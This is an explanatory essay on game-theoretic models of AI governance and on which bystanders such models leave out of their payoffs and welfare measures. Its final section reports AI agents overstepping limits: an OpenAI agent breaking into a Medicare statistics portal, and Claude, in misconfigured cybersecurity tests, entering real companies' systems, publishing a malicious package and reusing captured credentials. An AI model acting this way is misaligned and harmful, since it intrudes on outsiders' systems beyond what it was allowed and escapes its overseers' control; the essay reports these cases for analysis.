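# Who is left out when AI governance is modelled as a game among developers and regulators

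## What a game model of AI governance is, and what it means to be left out of one

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists have used it to study auctions, price wars and arms races, and researchers now also apply it to AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company policies that steer how firms develop AI and how people use it. They choose a few players, usually two or more companies that develop AI, sometimes with a regulator, a group of users or a pair of rival governments. They state what each player wants and can do, then work out what will happen. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) has exactly two players, AI firms that want commercial returns and regulators that want to limit the dangers without discouraging innovation.

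These models are deliberately small, because a model that included everyone would be impossible to solve. But the outcome still affects the people left out, and advice that is sound for the players in the model may be bad for everyone else. A short example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

### Two developers and a table

Two companies, A and B, are each about to release a new AI system. Each can develop carefully, testing for months before release, or hastily, releasing now and repairing later. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives each company's profit in the four possible cases, in hundreds of millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

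| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 2, 8 |
| **A is hasty** | 8, 2 | 6, 6 |

A and B are the players, meaning that they make choices inside the model. The numbers are their payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each player. If A hurries while B is still testing, A wins most of the customers and earns 8, and B earns 2. If both hurry, neither gets ahead, but both save the cost of testing and start selling sooner, so each earns 6 instead of the 4 it would earn if both were careful.

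We can predict what A will do by comparing its options one column at a time. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 8 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being careful and 6 by being hasty. Being hasty gives A 4 more either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both will be hasty. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A company that switched to careful development on its own would drop from 6 to 2. Many games have several equilibria, and theorists disagree about how to choose among them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains.

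The payoffs have the same order as those in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models played a repeated race. In each round, two safe companies earn 1.0 each, two unsafe ones earn 2.0 each, and a lone unsafe company earns 2.4 while its rival earns 0.6. The risk of playing unsafe is that the winning company loses its own earnings, and nobody outside the race has a payoff.

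A and B end up with 6 each, which they prefer to 4 each, so neither will ask a regulator for help. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, both players in that game prefer the outcome in which both hold back to the one in which neither does, yet each does better by not holding back. They therefore have their own reason to want a rule that binds them both.

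### Predicting what happens and judging whether it is good

An equilibrium is a prediction of what players will do if the payoffs are right. To judge whether the result is good, the modeller also needs a welfare function, a rule that adds up gains and losses to rank outcomes as better or worse overall. The simplest one adds the payoffs with equal weight. For the table, it gives 8 when both companies are careful, 10 when one is hasty and 12 when both are.

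Economists often personify the rule as a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the outcome that scores highest on the welfare function. If the planner adds up only A's and B's profits, it picks haste for both. That is also the equilibrium, so the modeller can report that the market needs no correction.

Judging takes more information than predicting. For the prediction, only the order of each player's own payoffs matters. Change A's 8, 6, 4 and 2 to 100, 7, 5 and 1, and A still hurries. A sum requires something further, namely that one unit for A is worth as much as one unit for B. Money makes this look natural, although a dollar can matter much more to one person than to another. Modellers can make the assumption explicit with welfare weights, which fix how much one party's gain or loss counts relative to another's:

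W = w_A × (A's payoff) + w_B × (B's payoff) + …

Setting every weight to 1 is also a choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that using any unweighted average already means taking a view about how to share out benefits.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, so identifying one doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But the usual game-theory definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, covers only the players. By that definition, moving from careful development by both companies to hasty development by both is a Pareto improvement, since A and B each go from 4 to 6, even if people outside the game end up worse off.

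A modeller can therefore leave people out of the prediction, out of the verdict, or out of both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the prediction from the verdict. In its illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule that serves the three labs best, this would take 69 months. Gan adds that this rule is not a social optimum, because the calculation omits consumers' gains and the losses of people outside the labs. Society might prefer a period longer or shorter than 69 months.

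The choice of standard can also determine whether spending on safety counts as too low or too high. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) measures the same predicted spending against two standards, the industry's total profit and a broader "market welfare". In the model, competing firms that build products on another company's model generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profit.

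### A bystander enters the table

We can now add a hospital that does not develop AI and has bought nothing from A or B. Each hasty release gives criminals a tool that costs the hospital 5, in the same units as the profits.

The hospital is an outsider, meaning anyone who is affected by the outcome but makes no choice in the model. Its loss is an external cost, which is a loss that falls on someone other than the people who cause it and that those people do not pay for. The idea goes back to the economist Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he described one person serving another for payment and, in doing so, harming third parties who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples is a factory that spoils a residential neighbourhood.

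| Outcome | A and B together | Hospital | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| One careful, one hasty | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Both hasty | 12 | −10 | 2 |

The equilibrium does not change, because A still compares 8 with 4 and 6 with 2, and neither comparison includes the hospital's loss. But haste by both companies, which was the best outcome when the planner added only the two profits, is the worst once the planner includes the hospital. A modeller who had reported that the market needed no correction would now have to report that it does, even though the model still predicts the same behaviour.

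Each additional hasty release raises the joint profit of A and B by 2, so the ranking reverses when the hospital loses more than 2 per hasty release. The ranking also depends on the hospital's welfare weight, w. If the loss stays at 5 and both companies switch from careful to hasty development, the total changes by 2 + 2 − 10w, which is negative whenever w is above 0.4. A planner who thought the hospital's losses only half as important as the companies' profits would still want both to be careful. Leaving the hospital out of the sum is equivalent to setting w at zero, which few people would defend explicitly.

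The hospital's loss changes the prediction only if it enters a player's payoff. This can happen without any law, because payoffs in game theory are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, and a company's managers may care about hospitals. Suppose A counts a share k of the harm as its own loss. Haste then brings A a net gain of 4 − 5k, so A switches to careful development only when k is above 0.8, and mild concern changes nothing. Mild concern could matter in a richer model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) remark in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms would slow down more readily if they felt any social losses. The disaster in their model ends only the two firms' profits. Taxes and liability can put the harm into the payoffs of companies that do not care. In either case, if A's payoff already includes the harm, adding the hospital's full loss to the welfare function counts that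 harm twice.

A Pareto improvement among the players can also be a loss overall. If A and B have both been careful and now sign a contract to drop the testing, each gains 2 but the hospital loses 10, so the total falls from 8 to 2. Redrafting the contract cannot fix this while the two companies are the only parties to it because, as Pigou explained, the harm falls on someone outside the contract. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) raises the same worry about cooperation in general, which by definition helps those who cooperate and may hurt those they exclude, as when sellers at an auction collude on prices.

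Outsiders can also gain from speed. If each hasty release brought some patients a useful treatment sooner, worth 3 to them, the totals would be 8, 13 and 18, and the case for haste would be stronger than if we counted only the companies' profits. Pigou gave as much room to uncharged benefits as to uncharged harms. One of his examples is a lamp at a private door that also lights the street. Adding outsiders corrects a model, but nobody can tell which way the advice will shift before putting in the numbers.

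### Four positions a person can hold

The hospital could appear in the model in four ways, and they lead to different results.

The hospital could be a player. Suppose no hasty release may go ahead without its consent. A would gain 4 by hurrying, so it would pay at most 4 for permission, but the hospital would want at least 5. A and the hospital make no deal, both companies stay careful, and the model's prediction changes. The effect of being a player depends on the moves available, though. A hospital that can only choose whether to buy better locks is also a player, and it may still lose heavily. Being a player also doesn't guarantee a place in the welfare function. A modeller can give the criminals a move and reasonably leave their takings out of the total.

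It could be a counted outsider, which makes no choices but whose gains and losses enter the welfare function, like the hospital in the second table. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a compact example, in which a firm's use of AI exposes it to cyber losses. The planner's score is the firm's profit minus e × p × L, where p × L is the firm's own expected loss and e is the harm to others as a multiple of that loss. The planner's problem is then the same as the firm's, but with the danger multiplied by 1 + e. The firm goes on as before until somebody acts on the planner's answer. Enough profit can also outweigh the hospital's losses in the planner's total. If the hospital had lost 1 instead of 5 from each hasty release, the planner would have approved the harm.

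The hospital could be an outsider whose losses the rules limit. The modeller then rules out any outcome in which the hospital loses more than a set amount, whatever the others would gain. Rights work this way, and so do safety floors such as the minimum safety level that Tsoy analyses. If the limit is 5, the companies cannot both be hasty. Their joint profit is then highest, at 10, when one of them is hasty and the hospital loses 5. If the limit is zero, both must be careful. A limit of 5 therefore gives a different answer from both ignoring the hospital's losses and counting them. It also makes A and B compete over which of them may be hasty, since that company earns 8 and the other earns 2.

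Some developers have written limits of this kind for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them. Under Meta's framework, for example, a "high" risk rating means "do not release" and a "critical" one means "stop development". These limits are voluntary, and the report notes that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, so a modeller who wanted to include such a limit in a game would have to supply the threshold.

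Finally, the hospital could be absent, with no move, no entry in the sum and no limit on its behalf. It was absent from the first table, where its loss could have been 10 or 10,000 without changing any figure. Absence can be hard to recognise when the game includes a regulator. The regulators in the model by Zhang and colleagues want to reduce the risks of AI, which could well include a hospital's losses. But the hospital is then present only through the regulator's payoff, and how much its losses matter depends on what the modeller assumes regulators want.

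## Finding out whom a published model counts

Published models, like the first table of A's and B's profits, rarely list the people they leave out. A reader can usually identify them in four steps.

1. List everyone who makes a choice in the model, including people whose only choice is whether to buy.
2. Take each player's payoff apart and write beside every term whose gain or loss it is.
3. Find the words the authors use for a good result, such as "welfare", "safe", "desired" or "better off", and the formula behind each word.
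4. Return to the introduction, write down who gets hurt in the story the authors tell there, and look for those people in the formulas.

The fourth step tends to reveal the most omissions, because introductions cover more than models do. A paper can open with cyberterrorism and then model a game in which the only possible loss is a developer's own. Such a model may be enough to predict behaviour, but not to recommend policy.

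### A regulator that earns when people adopt

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies a game among users, companies that create AI systems, and regulators. Each encounter involves one player of each type. The user adopts the system or stays away. The creator follows the safety rules, at an extra cost c_P, or ignores them. The regulator enforces the rules, at an extra cost c_R, or does nothing.

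A user who adopts the system gains b_U if it is safe and ε × b_U if it is unsafe, where ε is at most 1 and can be negative. The creator earns b_P when the user adopts, and loses u if a regulator punishes it for breaking the rules. The regulator receives funding b_R only when the user adopts, and loses v if it punishes a creator.

| User | Creator | Regulator | User gets | Creator gets | Regulator gets |
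|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Adopts | Safe | Does nothing | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Enforces | ε × b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Does nothing | ε × b_U | b_P | b_R |
| Stays away | Safe | Either | 0 | −c_P | −c_R if it enforces, otherwise 0 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Either | 0 | 0 | −c_R if it enforces, otherwise 0 |

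Whatever the other players do, a regulator that enforces earns c_R less than one that does nothing, and v less again if it has someone to punish. Regulators therefore stop enforcing. Creators then face no punishment, and safe development only costs them c_P, so they drop it. Users adopt the resulting unsafe systems if ε is positive and refuse them if it is negative. Heavier fines do not help, because nobody imposes them. This result comes from evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy whoever in their own group is doing better, so nobody in the model has to reason through these steps.

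They then try two remedies. In one, the government pays regulators a reward for each offender they catch. Regulators then profit from enforcement only while there are offenders, so once creators comply, regulators slacken and unsafe development returns. In the other, users look up the regulator's record and adopt only if it is good, so a lax regulator loses its funding. In simulations with b_R set at 4, the second remedy produced safe development and full trust when enforcement cost 0.5. It failed when enforcement cost 5, more than the funding at stake.

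Applying the four steps shows that the players are users, creators and regulators. The regulator's payoff includes its funding and expenses but not anyone's injuries. The paper's desired outcome is that all creators build trustworthy systems and all users trust them. Harm falls only on users, through ε.

Suppose a voice-cloning tool serves its buyer well and helps him defraud strangers. For the buyer, ε is close to 1. Alalawi and colleagues write that when ε is positive, "it is always beneficial to adopt even unsafe AI", which is true of the buyer. They also find that when enforcement is expensive, users who check the regulator's record adopt less in this low-risk case than they otherwise would. The paper treats this lower adoption as a drawback of the remedy, but it would benefit the strangers.

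### Two firms and a safety score

Large AI companies build general-purpose models that often reach the public through a second firm, which adapts them for uses such as medical screening or customer service. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a "fine-tuning game" to ask which of the two firms a safety rule should bind.

The regulator announces a minimum safety level for either firm or both. The two firms agree how to split the revenue. The upstream firm builds the general model to safety level x, and the downstream firm then raises its safety to a final level y. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

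In the simplest version safety is the only thing customers pay for, so revenue rises in step with y. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With the revenue split evenly and the other constants set to 1:

upstream profit = ½y − x²

downstream profit = ½y − (y − x)²

Without a rule, we can solve the game backwards, starting with the downstream firm. It gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, and its cost rises faster the more it adds, so it adds 0.25 whatever x is. The upstream firm knows this, so it expects each unit it adds to raise the final product's safety by one unit. It therefore faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product's final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

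Now the regulator requires only the downstream firm to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but under the rule the upstream firm no longer needs to contribute. If it adds nothing, the downstream firm must reach 0.49 alone, at a cost of 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, which leaves it 0.0049, still better than walking away. The upstream firm gives up 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it contributes nothing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

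Before the rule, any cut by the upstream firm lowered the final safety level by the same amount, and the firm lost revenue as a result. The rule makes the downstream firm make up the shortfall. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this one-attribute game some floor just below the unregulated level reduces safety for every revenue split, except those that give everything to one firm. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety in this way. They also work through a case where the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The upstream firm then takes about 88% of the revenue, the downstream firm makes zero profit, and safety is again 0.49.

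| Rule | Upstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Upstream must reach 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The last row shows the paper's more surprising result, that a rule on both firms raises safety and both firms' profits. Each firm pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but collects only half the revenue, so without a rule both do too little. They cannot fix this by promising to do more. If the upstream firm built to 0.5, the downstream firm would do best by stopping at 0.75, which would earn it 0.3125 and leave its partner with 0.125. The upstream firm can foresee this, so it doesn't build to 0.5. A binding floor prevents the downstream firm from stopping short, which is why the paper calls regulation a commitment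 device. Both effects also appeared in the paper's 49,686 numerical games, which added performance as a second attribute.

This model gives payoffs to the two firms but not to the regulator, which sets the floors. A Pareto improvement in the players' utilities here means that both firms earn more, and the paper reports the safety level alongside. The introduction mentions biased output, manipulation of users and unemployment. According to the paper, a single number, y, captures all such concerns.

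The model therefore represents bystanders only slightly, through y, since a higher y is presumably better for them. But y doesn't show who gets hurt, and the model doesn't specify how much profit an increase in y is worth. In the example, the firms' joint profit is highest at exactly y = 1. If the floor rises to 1.2 and the upstream firm is responsible for half, each firm's profit falls slightly, to 0.24. Someone the product could injure might well want the higher floor, but the model has no way to weigh that against the lost profit.

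### Races in which only the racers can lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early race model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety work to skip. Skipping more improves its chance of finishing first but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is between 0 and 1, and it is lower the more the teams dislike each other. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams, more enmity and better information about one another's capabilities can each increase the danger.

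In this model, every team suffers the same loss from a disaster, whether it destroys a laboratory or a continent. Harm to everyone else enters the model only through the teams' dislike of that outcome. The paper does at least use the probability of disaster as its measure, which outsiders also care about.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different measure. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field, which brings a prize B. They also share a smaller market benefit b in each round. Safe development costs c per round. Unsafe development is free and s times as fast, but carries a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. In any round, someone may also expose the unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

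When the prize can be won soon, it outweighs all other payoffs. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner than two safe ones and so earn s times as much per round, but they lose their earnings with probability p_r. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if s × (1 − p_r) is less than 1, that is, if p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe behaviour will spread is a separate question. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and in both cases it moves at the higher speed and risks the setback. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safety has the higher expected payoff only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

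For s = 1.5 the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78 developers act safely and are better off for it. Between the thresholds they face a dilemma, racing unsafely although all would earn more by being careful, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Below 0.33 developers race unsafely and earn more by doing so. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that regulating it would reduce social welfare.

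When the prize is far off, the advice can reverse. If b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, with a 50% chance of exposure in each round and a 20% setback risk, then two safe developers earn 1 each per round, ignoring the distant prize, while two unsafe ones would earn 1.2 each. Yet safe behaviour spreads, because exposure is so likely. In cases like this, the paper concludes that policy should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

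Han and colleagues define "social welfare" as "the average benefits spread over the population", and the population consists of the racing developers. Their introduction mentions espionage, cyberterrorism and disaster scenarios, but in these formulas the setback harms only the developer that cut corners. They acknowledge that society might suffer too, but when they let the damage spread, the results they report are for damage that the race participants share. In the distant race, that sharing encourages more risk-taking, which they count as a gain in welfare. In the example, the two developers together gain 0.4 a round from abandoning safety, so counting a bystander who lost more than that would reverse the recommendation.

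Later work has kept the same payoffs and changed other parts of the model. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the developers on networks. When a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few, unsafe behaviour becomes rarer in almost every case they simulate. A regular grid, on which everyone has the same number of rivals, makes little difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulation is less necessary than the original model suggested, but they use the earlier paper's comparison of developers' payoffs to define the region that needs regulation.

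### The same race with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of this race online. Each participant ran a company against one opponent and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. The round payoffs are those of the Han model with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of exposure. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had made more progress won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

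A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose it half the time faced half that chance. A setback took away everything the player had earned, but only players who won or tied could have one.

Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 9 + 50 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe get 18 + 50 = 68 each if they avoid a setback, so they average about 61 when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the lowest risk, then, both players did slightly better on average if they both always chose Unsafe.

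Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. They did choose Unsafe more often at 10% than at either higher level. One figure caption reverses this result, but the test statistics and the regression signs agree with each other. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had departed from their model.

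The opponent's choices best predicted a player's behaviour. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was less robust than the paper's title implies. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, and the paper cautions against reading them as causal.

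Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, recorded 60 sequences of play for each, and compared the first five rounds with the human data. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, through 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but the average doesn't show how the sequences differed. The researchers found eleven typical patterns, which together covered 87% of the sequences. All eleven occurred among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

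It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven, answered 685 test questions about it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it reconstructed the current state of a race correctly only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Language models' choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of how AI systems would make real safety decisions.

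Neither experiment included anyone outside the race who could lose anything. A participant who chose Unsafe risked only her own points, and if she finished behind, she did not risk even those. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among their limitations and note that many real safety failures harm other people. Their results show how people respond to a rival and to their own risk, but the design could not test whether the same people would slow down to spare a stranger.

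### A welfare measure with distant owners and no supplier

Some papers do define welfare carefully, and the reader then has to check whom the definition includes and whom it leaves out. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region of local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use generative AI. Each firm either keeps its team of specialists, who work with the AI, or replaces some or all of them with pay-per-use AI. A firm that keeps its team has a fixed payroll but earns a better margin. Staff also spend part of their wages locally, so each firm's payroll supports the other firms' sales.

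An example with invented numbers that meet the model's conditions shows how this can trap a region. In it, a full team costs 1. After paying the AI supplier, a firm with a team keeps 90% of its sales and a fully automated firm keeps 40%. Clients from elsewhere spend 1.6 at each firm, and workers spend half their wages locally.

| | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
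| Every firm keeps its team | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Every firm automates | 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Both rows are equilibria. If everyone has a team, a firm that automates alone drops from 0.89 to 0.84. If everyone has automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone drops from 0.64 to 0.44. All firms would rather be in the first row, but none can get there by itself. The proposed solution is a payment from automated firms to those that keep their teams, which needs no public money and ends once every firm has its team back.

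The model's welfare measure is the joint surplus of the region's workers and the firms' owners, wherever the owners live. It leaves out the AI supplier and the buyers. Leaving out the buyers is reasonable because in this model they pay the same price for a given quality whatever the firms do, so their welfare doesn't change.

Reading each term, the second step of the procedure, shows that a worker's gain in the measure is her wage minus the value of what she would otherwise be doing. The example uses the fixed-wage version of the model, in which those two amounts are equal, so a worker who loses her job loses nothing in the measure. The whole gain from keeping teams, 0.25 per firm, goes to the owners. If they all live elsewhere, the region's residents gain nothing.

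Banerjee and Wang check what happens when only residents count, and find that still no outcome is better for residents than keeping teams. If residents own part of the firms or wages rise with employment, keeping teams is the only best outcome. Otherwise, residents are indifferent.

Unlike the owners, the supplier does better when firms automate. It collects 10% of 2.1, or 0.21, from each firm that has a team, and 60% of 1.6, or 0.96, from each automated firm. When the region keeps its teams, the supplier takes in 0.75 less per firm. If more than a third of that 0.75 would have been profit, the supplier loses more than the owners gain, and including the supplier in the sum makes automation the better outcome.

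A regional government has an obvious reason to ignore a distant supplier, and the model assumes that the region is too small to affect the supplier's prices or its decision to train a model. But the government would have as much reason to ignore distant owners, whom the main measure includes. The check on residents resolves this inconsistency for the region, but the calculation would have to be redone for a national government with both the owners and the supplier on its territory.

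### The models compared

The table applies the four steps to each model. The third column lists who can lose something in the model's formulas. This list is often much shorter than the one in the paper's introduction.

| Model | Players | Who bears harm in the formulas | What the authors call good | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alalawi and colleagues | Users, creators, regulators | Users who adopt an unsafe system | Trustworthy systems that users trust | People harmed by systems that others adopt |
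| Laufer and colleagues | An upstream and a downstream firm, under floors that a regulator sets | Nobody in particular; one number stands for all safety | Higher profits for both firms, and a higher safety level | Customers and bystanders, except through that number |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Competing development teams | All the teams equally | A lower chance of disaster | Everyone outside the teams |
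| Han and colleagues; Cimpeanu and colleagues | Competing developers | Developers that skip safety work | A higher average payoff for the developers | Users and the public |
| Fernández Domingos and Han; Pham and colleagues | People or language models in the role of companies | An unsafe player who wins or ties | No verdict; they measure how often players choose Unsafe | Anyone outside the race |
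| Banerjee and Wang | Local service firms | Firms that lose sales, and workers if wages fall | A larger joint surplus for workers and owners | The AI supplier |

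## Deciding who else should count

A model's formulas show who is missing, but any model leaves out almost everyone. To repair one, a modeller needs a list of the people the players' choices affect, and then reasons for adding some and leaving out others.

### Starting the list from recorded cases

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia,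 the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister to the same effect. The case still adds to the list the agency's staff, who spent days confirming and repairing the weakness, and patients, who bore a risk that apparently did not come true.

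Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found similar cases when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests asked Claude to break into fictional networks and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In one test, Claude reached several hundred rows of data in a real company's database. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials captured there to get further into the company's systems. In a third test, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

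The number of outsiders these tests affected depends on what counts as an effect. Claude entered the systems of three organisations, but its package ran on 15 machines and its scan touched about 9,000 targets. Complaints would not have settled the number, because the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing. These figures also leave out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported, which Anthropic set aside for later assessment.

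Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In a game model, the relevant choice would be how much a developer spends on isolating its tests. If the model counts only the developer's payoff, it includes what the developer saves by spending less but leaves out the three organisations.

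Other losses come from AI development going as planned. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists residents who pay higher utility bills near data centres, workers whom AI systems replace, creators whose work trains the models, and people whose private data are leaked. For example, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of data centres. Utilities build for the demand they forecast, and if demand falls short, they may spread the cost over all their customers, including households that use no more electricity than before.

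Data can also expose people who never supplied any. If a woman uploads her genetic profile to a health service, the service learns something about her brother's risk of disease, even though he never agreed to this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) treats this "externality of inference" as part of the economics of data. The woman weighs her own gains and risks when she decides to share, so a model of a company and its users will leave her brother out.

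The word "stakeholder" is of limited help in deciding who else should count. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) looks beyond users to people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with them, such as the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums in protest at the company's data deals. This definition includes people whose work feeds a system, but it excludes the hospital in the earlier example, which loses 5 from every hasty release but influences no AI system. Widening the term to anyone a system can affect would include the hospital, but Ajmani and colleagues themselves ask whether everyone is then a stakeholder when AI systems are open to the public.

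### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

Economists have faced this problem in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up in money what a project would give people and take from them. The analyst has to decide which people to include. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, called this the question of standing, by analogy with the right to bring a case to court. Someone with standing has the right to have their gains and losses counted.

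They describe four ways an analyst can grant it: letting people take part in the decision, counting their preferences, counting their welfare if they cannot express preferences, or accepting a representative they did not choose. In a game model, taking part makes someone a player, and counting their preferences or welfare makes them a counted outsider. The hard cases they discuss include criminals, foreigners and the unborn. The unborn also raise the question of whether a loss matters less because it is far in the future.

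Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, separate three questions: where to draw the boundary, who inside it has standing, and which of their preferences to count. Whether to count foreigners falls under the first question, and whether to count thieves falls under the second and third.

A model's advice can depend on whether it counts criminals' gains. Suppose the criminals who attack the hospital keep 4 of the 5 that it loses. If the planner includes their gains, each hasty release causes a net loss of only 1 outside the companies and earns the companies 2. The totals become 8 when both companies are careful, 9 when one is hasty and 10 when both are, so haste is best again, as it is whenever the criminals keep more than 3.

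Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, traces the dispute to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 model of crime subtracts the offender's gain from the victim's loss. George Stigler objected that society puts no positive value on what someone gains from murder or arson. Lewin and Trumbull added that criminal law expresses a moral judgement and doesn't merely set a price. David Friedman countered that if we sort people into the deserving and the undeserving before we start, the analysis only repeats what we assumed. Miceli leans towards Friedman's view, because who counts as the offender depends on how the law has assigned rights, and that assignment may itself be in dispute.

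Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, offers the workable rule that a thief's gain counts as zero, except when the question is whether the act should be illegal at all. Nobody is proposing to legalise fraud with cloned voices, so a modeller can leave out the fraudster's profit. Training AI on books without the authors' permission is different, because in one American case that Faivre and Cen describe, the court held that it was fair use. A model used to help decide whether such training should be legal has to count the developer's gain as well as the author's loss, or its assumptions will determine the answer.

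The disagreement over foreigners is about how far to extend the count, as Dobes (2017) recounts in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. One leading textbook would have an American study of acid rain in Canada count only what Americans would pay to reduce it. Trumbull, who wrote the first reply to Whittington and MacRae in 1990, saw no reason why a border should require an analyst to ignore effects on the other side. Whittington and MacRae responded by asking how far beyond the border the counting should then continue.

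The choice of whose losses to count can greatly change an estimate. Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally about Environmental Policy* cites an estimate that only 7 to 23 percent of the damage from a ton of American carbon dioxide falls inside the United States. In the Medicare portal case, the whole direct loss fell abroad, so an American analysis that counted only losses to Americans would record it as zero.

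Some analysts compromise by giving people without standing a welfare weight below 1. Dobes reports anecdotal evidence that analysts in New South Wales count benefits to such people at 40 percent, but calls these weights ultimately arbitrary. The choice of weight would decide the hospital example, where haste and care tie at 40 percent. The planner would choose haste at 39 percent and care at 41 percent.

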